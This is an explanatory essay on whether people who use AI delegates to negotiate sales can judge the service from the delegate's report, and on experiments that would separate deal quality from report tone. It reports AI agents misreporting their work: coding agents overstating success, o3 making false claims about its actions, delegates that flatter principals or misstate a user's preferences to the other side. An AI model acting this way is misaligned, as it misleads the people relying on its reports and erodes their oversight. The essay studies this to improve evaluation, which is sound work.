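In Project Deal, having the stronger Claude model raised people's satisfaction with their deals by 0.217 points, also on a seven-point scale. Flattery had about twice that effect on ratings of quality. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people different questions, but it suggests that a report's tone could affect a rating more than a real difference in the quality of the bargaining.

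Flattery probably raises ratings by less than 0.46 points compared with a plain report. In the live experiment, the researchers told one model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. A delegate's equivalent would be telling the user "you set a shrewd target" or "you set a foolish one". A neutral report might get a rating between the two, or one as high as the flattering report's.

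People may also care less about praise for their target price than about support in a quarrel with a friend. The studies involved no money or deal, and the model flattered the user rather than praising its own work. But a delegate could easily do both, for example by telling the principal that her clever instructions made such a good sale possible.

Disclosing that an AI wrote a report may not reduce the influence of any flattery in it. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. AI systems wrote all the replies, and the flattering ones influenced participants' judgement of the dispute about equally under either label.

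### Persuasion with many claims

A delegate might persuade its principal with apparent facts instead of flattery. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

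In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

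The participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

If principals read reports in the same way, a long account of the bicycle sale with dozens of specific details could impress them whether or not the details were true. Principals would have even less chance of checking the details than people reading claims about public policy, because they can't look up what the buyer told the delegate. This inference is uncertain, because the limit on the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims.

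Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. A platform that asks for a rating as soon as the principal has read the report may be asking when the report's influence is strongest. Waiting might help, but the principal would remember less about the sale.

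These conversations were quite unlike reports on a deal. They lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment, and the persuader tried throughout to change the other person's mind. A report might be a single paragraph, which leaves less room to persuade. But the principal believes its author is working for her, so she may be less guarded than someone arguing with a stranger about politics.

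### Agents that overstate their own success

Research on AI agents that do other kinds of work comes closer to the delegate's situation, because those agents report on work they have just done for the reader. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) catalogues false or unsupported claims that programming agents made to their users. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated the agent's success. The largest group, 110 claims, exaggerated how complete the work was.

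In another 56 claims, agents treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent ran a test that didn't use the program's actual services, then told its user that the program should now "start normally". The user immediately tried again, and the program still hung. A negotiating delegate could similarly report that it had found the best available price when it had only found the first buyer to stop haggling.

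The 69.3% is a share of the problematic claims and doesn't measure how often agents make them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation because it sorts users' own accounts of what went wrong when they delegated work to AI agents. In 679 of these accounts (10.3%), the agent had misstated what it had done. One agent reported that the work was done, and the user later found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged.

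Such accounts include only the misstatements that users discovered. Programmers have a fairly good chance of discovering them because they can open the file or run the program. The bicycle seller has no similar way to check, so false claims about a negotiation could be just as common but produce far fewer complaints.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents commonly oversell incomplete work. As a possible explanation, it suggests that evaluators who see only the final report may rate an admission of partial work below a claim to have finished. Training on such ratings would then penalise candour. The paper did not test this explanation, but it cites OpenAI's conclusion that an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

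The same pressure could apply to a negotiating delegate. Suppose a principal asks it to contact three buyers and it contacts only one. She might rate it 4 out of 7 if its report admits this, and 6 if the report says it "explored the market". The sale is the same either way, but a developer who trained the delegate on her ratings would teach it to write the second report. These ratings are invented, and how much principals would penalise the admission is unknown.

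### Changing the report and nothing else

There seems to be no published experiment in which people read different reports from a delegate about the same negotiated deal and then rated the deal, though a small one could easily have escaped notice.

*Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions* (2023) comes fairly close to such a study. It examines explanations of why a central program that calculates solutions for several parties at once chose one solution over another. People rated their satisfaction with the solution before and after an explanation. Their satisfaction changed in one of two problem settings (*p* < 0.01) but not in the other (*p* = 0.5). Satisfaction didn't differ reliably between the types of explanation in either setting.

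That result suggests that an explanation can sometimes change how people feel about an unchanged solution, but it doesn't readily apply to a delegate's report, because nobody had negotiated the solution and the explanation didn't describe anyone's effort or loyalty. People may also change a rating just because they are asked twice.

Novemsky and Schweitzer's coin experiments also come close to this case, since every reader imagined making the same purchase and only the facts in the story varied. But those facts came from researchers who had nothing to gain from a high rating, so readers had no reason to be suspicious. If a reader's own delegate told her that her friend had overpaid, she might wonder why it brought the subject up.

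### Fair explanations and discounted boasts

A report can raise a principal's satisfaction without manipulating her. Suppose she hopes to get $90 for her bicycle, and the delegate sells it for $65 to a buyer who could pay at most $70. She is disappointed until the delegate shows her that five similar bicycles sold for $50 to $65 that month. The report raises her rating without changing the deal, but the higher rating is more accurate because her original target was unrealistic. She would be worse informed if the delegate refused to explain the price in order to keep her rating independent of the report.

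A delegate's account of its effort can be legitimate for the same reason. If the record shows that the delegate contacted six buyers and turned down two low offers, telling the principal so gives her evidence of its fidelity. The same account would mislead her if the delegate had contacted only one buyer.

Whether an explanation is fair depends partly on whether the same kind of explanation would make a bad deal look bad. A delegate that always reports recent prices for similar bicycles will sometimes look good and sometimes bad, so its principals' ratings should follow the quality of the deals more closely. A delegate that mentions recent prices only when they are low will raise its ratings and make them less informative, even though every price it reports is genuine. The difference is hard to see in a single report, but an evaluator could find it by comparing many reports with their records.

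People may also discount what a delegate says in its own favour. Most homeowners have probably met an estate agent who called every sale a triumph, and they may ignore such language from an AI system too. The withdrawn GPT-4o update gives some support to this idea. Users in the small trial seemed to like it, but Cheng and colleagues mention a public backlash against its sycophancy after the full release, so very obvious flattery may put people off once they see enough of it.

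The other experiments are less encouraging. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements, and training the model still led them to approve many more wrong answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants barely noticed when claims were inaccurate. But neither study showed people an agent praising its own work, which would give them the clearest reason to be sceptical. How much principals discount a delegate's self-praise is therefore an open question, and the answer might change as they make more sales.

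Discounting can also penalize honest delegates. If the principal assumes that every delegate exaggerates its effort by half, one that truthfully reports twenty messages of hard bargaining gets credit for about thirteen, and the easiest way for it to get full credit is to claim thirty. Discounting doesn't correct for omissions either. The principal could ignore every boast in the report on the $65 sale and still not know that someone else had offered $80.

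## Study designs that separate the deal, the report and the rating

When one delegate gets higher satisfaction ratings than another, it may have made better deals or written more flattering reports, or its principals may be easier to please. An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying the deal and the report independently and giving each participant one combination at random.

### A two-by-two experiment

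Suppose every participant has a bicycle to sell, would accept $40, and faces a buyer who would pay up to $100. Half of them get a good deal, a sale at $85 (a surplus share of 0.75), and half get a poor one, a sale at $65 (0.42). Within each half, some participants read a neutral report that gives only the price and the date of payment. The others read a persuasive report, which adds praise for their instructions and a story of hard bargaining. Everyone then rates their satisfaction with the deal from 1 to 7. These average ratings are invented:

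| Deal | Neutral report | Persuasive report |
|---|---|---|
| Poor ($65) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Good ($85) | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The *main effect* of the deal is the average difference in ratings between good and poor deals, here 4.6 − 4.4 = 0.2 points. It measures how much ratings depend on the quality of the deal. The main effect of the report, 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6 points, measures how much they depend on the writing. With these figures, a delegate would raise its rating three times as much by writing the persuasive report as by getting an extra $20.

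The *interaction* measures whether the effect of the deal depends on the report. Principals rate good deals 0.4 points higher than poor ones after reading neutral reports, but rate them the same after reading persuasive ones, so the interaction is −0.4. If the persuasive reports had raised the ratings of both kinds of deal by 0.6, the interaction would be zero. Ratings would then still separate good deals from poor ones among delegates that write similar reports, but would mislead anyone comparing delegates that write differently. A positive interaction would mean that the persuasive reports helped principals tell good deals from poor ones, as they might by listing recent prices.

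A negative interaction can also come from the scale's upper limit. If people with good deals give an average rating of 6.5 out of 7 after a neutral report, a persuasive report can raise that average by at most half a point, but it can raise the ratings of poor deals by more. This is a particular risk in pilots with simulated principals. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), language models playing users rated the detail of the help they got at 1.997 out of 2, while independent annotators rated it at 1.873.

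The experimenter should vary the price as well as the buyer's limit. If every bicycle sold for $65 and only the limit differed, participants with neutral reports would read identical text, and any difference between their ratings would be due to chance.

The experimenter should also ask principals what share of the surplus they think they got. Unlike a satisfaction rating, this estimate has a correct answer. The true shares differ by 0.33, so if estimates were only 0.05 higher after good deals than after bad ones, principals would have detected about 15% of the real difference. If persuasive reports raise the estimates, they have changed what principals believe about the deal, and the experimenter can check those beliefs against the true shares to see whether they became more accurate. If the reports raise only satisfaction, principals may have enjoyed the praise or compared the price with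 a different reference point.

Willingness to reuse the delegate is the measure closest to the decision a principal will make, and it can differ between groups that are equally satisfied. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an AI agent and then saw examples of how its behaviour had changed. Their satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly with how the examples were chosen. But people who saw strongly contrasting examples delegated to the agent most often, and they were the only group for whom the agents they delegated to were significantly better than the ones they didn't. Zhu and colleagues found that some people choose an assistant because it leaves them in control, so a study should give every group the same power to refuse a deal.

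Deals that the experimenter prepares in advance are the easiest to use, because everyone in a group then sees the same sale. Olekalns and Smith (2018) did something similar in *A Satisfied Mind*, where they showed people preset pairs of outcomes for themselves and another party and asked how satisfied they were. However, prepared deals leave out the participant's own briefing. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, an initial briefing alone produced about half of the payout gain that came from a fully involved user, while a user who sent only neutral messages produced no gain. An experiment with prepared deals can therefore show how people judge deals, but not how good their own deals would have been.

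### Recognition as a detection task

To measure recognition, the experimenter can ask every principal whether her delegate served her badly. A *hit* is a badly served principal who says yes, and a *false alarm* is a well-served one who says yes. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which tested how well people spot hazards in images, gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

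*d*′ = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *Z* converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it. If 60% of badly served principals and 45% of well-served ones say they were badly served, *d*′ = 0.25 − (−0.13), or about 0.38.

The formula assumes that each principal forms an impression of how bad the service was, and that impressions follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At a sensitivity of zero, principals can't tell good service from bad. At 0.38, with equal numbers in each group, their answers are right 57.5% of the time.

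*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) emphasises the difference between sensitivity (*d*′) and the *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding that something is wrong. Suppose reassuring reports cut the two rates from 60% and 45% to 20% and 11%. Complaints fall by more than two thirds, but *d*′ is still about 0.38. A company that counted complaints would think its service had greatly improved, even though its principals had only begun to need more evidence before complaining.

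Being slow to complain can be reasonable. If only one delegate in ten serves its principal badly, principals who never complain are right 90% of the time, while those who answer at the 60% and 45% rates are right less than 56% of the time. Similarly, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that accepting AI advice more readily improves people's decisions when the AI is more accurate than they are.

When *d*′ is low, principals may lack access to the cues that would reveal bad service, or they may have access but fail to detect them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws this distinction. An experimenter could test for missing information by giving only some principals the full transcript. If those principals show higher sensitivity, the others lacked information they could have used.

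When people compare two delegates directly, *d*′ is √2 times *Z* of the share who choose the better one. In Anthropic's experiment, 17 of 28 people preferred their Opus bundle, which also implies a *d*′ of about 0.38, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.1.

Asking people how noticeable a failure was can't replace this test. Participants in *Babysitting AI Agents* described a time when an AI agent had let them down and rated how easy the failure was to notice, so the ratings leave out any failure they never noticed.

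### How many participants are enough

A common rule for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the expected difference between their averages in standard deviations. (This *d* is not the sensitivity *d*′.) The 16 rounds 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The rule gives about 400 people per group for a difference of 0.2 and 64 for a difference of 0.5.

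In the two-by-two experiment, each main effect compares one half of the participants with the other half, so 800 people in total are enough to detect main effects of 0.2. An interaction of 0.2 requires about 3,200, because it is a difference between two differences and has twice the standard error. If persuasive reports only halved a 0.2 difference between good and poor deals, the interaction would be 0.1 and the experiment would need about 12,800 people. Making the poor deal much worse would probably be more practical.

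Asking a more sensitive question can also reduce the number of participants a study needs. In Novemsky and Schweitzer's truck exercise, hearing another pair's price changed students' judgement of how well they had done relative to others by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly twice its effect on their satisfaction. By the rule, detecting an effect of 0.6 takes about 44 people per group, compared with about 178 for an effect of 0.3.

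*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) shows that researchers can gain precision by adding measures instead of people, especially when each measure is noisy. Suppose half the variation in answers to a single satisfaction question is noise. If a study needs 400 people per group with one such question, it would need only 250 if it averaged the answers to four, provided their errors are independent.

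Distinguishing the 60% from the 45% in the recognition example takes about 170 principals per group with a yes-or-no question. It would take about 111 per group with a rating scale that fully captured their impressions of the service.

### Running the same mandate again

An evaluator can give another delegate the same briefing and simulated buyer, much as Anthropic did with its parallel markets, so that any consistent difference in price comes from the delegates.

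Repeating the negotiation with simulated buyers takes little more than computing time, but a real buyer who has to bargain repeatedly over a bicycle he can buy only once may not take every round seriously.

A single extra run provides little evidence. Suppose each delegate's prices have a standard deviation of $10 and one delegate gets $5 more on average. If each sells the bicycle once, the better delegate gets the higher price only 64% of the time, and the sample-size rule requires 64 runs of each. The delegates may also share a weakness, particularly if they run on the same model, in which case neither result shows what a good delegate would have achieved.

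### Rating the deal before and after a benchmark

In another design, the principal rates the deal, sees a benchmark such as the average price other delegates got from the same buyer, and then rates the deal again. The change in her rating measures how much the first one depended on her not knowing the benchmark.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, ran a similar study with 200 people, who used a chatbot to shop for products whose features only the chatbot could see. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied the training ratings for both.

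| Ratings used to train the chatbot | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Actual benefit to the shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Before learning the outcome, shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one was serving them much worse. Afterwards, their ratings differed by more than a point.

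These chatbots advised shoppers rather than negotiating for them, and an unsuitable product is easier to recognize as a failure than a low share of the surplus. To apply the design to delegates, researchers would also need a fair benchmark, which means paying for parallel runs or collecting prices for similar sales.

People may change their rating simply because someone asks twice, so a control group should rate the deal twice without seeing a benchmark. The first rating might also influence the second. A useful check for a related problem is to randomly assign each person to answer a question before or after the treatment, as *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) discusses.

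*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, reports that Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that asking the same people repeatedly gave similar results to comparing separate groups, with considerably more precision. It is less certain that this holds for people who have just learned that their own delegate did badly.

The main objection to the design is that a benchmark may lower satisfaction even with a good deal. Novemsky and Schweitzer found signs of this when they told people the other side's limit. They suggest that the limit draws a negotiator's attention to the money she didn't get, and that it mixes her judgment of how well she did with her judgment of whether the split was fair. They expected these problems to be smaller with prices from outside the negotiation. A seller who got $85 would probably be pleased to learn that other delegates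 averaged $75 from the same buyer, but disappointed to learn that the buyer would have paid $100. Other delegates' prices are therefore the better benchmark for a satisfaction survey, although the researcher needs the limit to calculate surplus share.

The results of Liang and colleagues are mildly reassuring, because the average rating of the better chatbot hardly changed after the outcome (*p* = 0.90). But the 95% interval for the change, estimated from the spread of the ratings, is about −0.28 to 0.32, so a modest fall is still possible.

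The design can work even if a benchmark lowers everyone's ratings. Suppose ratings fall from 5.5 to 4.9 after good deals and from 5.3 to 3.6 after poor ones. The gap between the groups has grown from 0.2 points to 1.3, so the ratings are much more informative about the deals. An evaluator should compare the gaps and not treat a fall in ratings as proof of bad service. The principals are still worse off for being less satisfied, and a company might reasonably let them choose whether to see the benchmark.

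### Independent reports, paid estimates and delayed ratings

An evaluator can isolate the effect of the delegate's own account by having a third party write a second report from the transcript and showing each principal one of the two at random. The independent report may also mention conduct that the delegate would leave out. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, agents sometimes told the other side that a user's flexible preference was a fixed condition. This happened in 17.35% of negotiations with a user and 2.92% of those without one.

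Somebody has to read each transcript, which takes time and exposes a private conversation. The two reports may also differ in style as well as candour, since the third party may write more clearly or more dully than the delegate. Using the same template for both would help. But a transcript won't contain the buyer's limit or an offer from someone the delegate never contacted, so even an independent report can leave the principal with a mistaken view of the deal.

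Paying principals for accurate estimates separates what they believe about the deal from politeness or a good mood. For example, an experimenter could pay a bonus of $2 × (1 − error²) for estimating the surplus share, so someone who guesses 0.80 when the truth is 0.42 gets $1.71 instead of $2. Under this rule, a person who cares only about her average payment does best by reporting her average belief. The method requires money for bonuses and knowledge of the true share, so it is usually limited to experiments. Payment also can't give principals information they don't have. The 29 cents at stake may be too little to make them think carefully, but a larger bonus could lead them to research prices, and their estimates would then no longer reflect the beliefs behind their ratings.

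Delayed ratings test whether a report's effect lasts. If the effect fades, a later rating will depend less on how the delegate described the sale. Asking each person once, at a randomly chosen time, is better than asking everyone twice, because people asked twice may repeat their first answer. The evaluator has to wait, and some people won't reply. If 60% reply, getting 400 answers per group means recruiting about 667 people per group. Those who reply may differ from those who don't. They may also have forgotten the sale by then or learned something new about prices. No published study seems to have tested paid estimates or delayed ratings with the principals of AI negotiators.

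### Reading satisfaction, surplus share and conduct together

An evaluator with all three kinds of evidence can use the pattern they form to decide what to check next. Here, "conduct" means what the record shows about the delegate's diligence, candour and respect for the limits of its authority.

| Satisfaction | Surplus share | Conduct | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
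| High | High | Good | Faithful and capable service, or an easy buyer | Other delegates' results with the same buyer |
| High | High | Poor | A good price despite a breach, such as an unauthorised promise | Whether she knows about the breach |
| High | Low | Good | She valued speed or goodwill, or the delegate bargained weakly | What she asked for before the sale |
| High | Low | Poor | Bad service she hasn't recognised | Her rating after an independent report |
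| Low | High | Good | An unrealistic target, or a preference the score leaves out | Her target and her briefing |
| Low | High | Poor | She objects to how the delegate behaved | What she saw or later learned |
| Low | Low | Good | A limit on the delegate's skill, or bad luck | Parallel runs with the same briefing |
| Low | Low | Poor | Carelessness or disloyalty | Whether results change with the delegate's incentives |

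A satisfied principal with a low surplus share may have been served very well. Suppose the seller is about to move abroad, and storing the bicycle costs her $10 a day. She tells her delegate to sell quickly, and it gets $65 that afternoon from a buyer who would have paid $100. Holding out for $85 would have taken four days and left her with $45 after storage. Her surplus share is only 0.42, but the quick sale left her $20 better off. Goodwill can also justify a low share, for example if the buyer is a neighbour and she asked the delegate not to press him.

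The evaluator should look for the seller's wishes in the briefing, or in something else the delegate knew before it agreed to the price. If she mentions speed only after reading a report that praises the "quick sale", her wish for speed may have come from the delegate's report.
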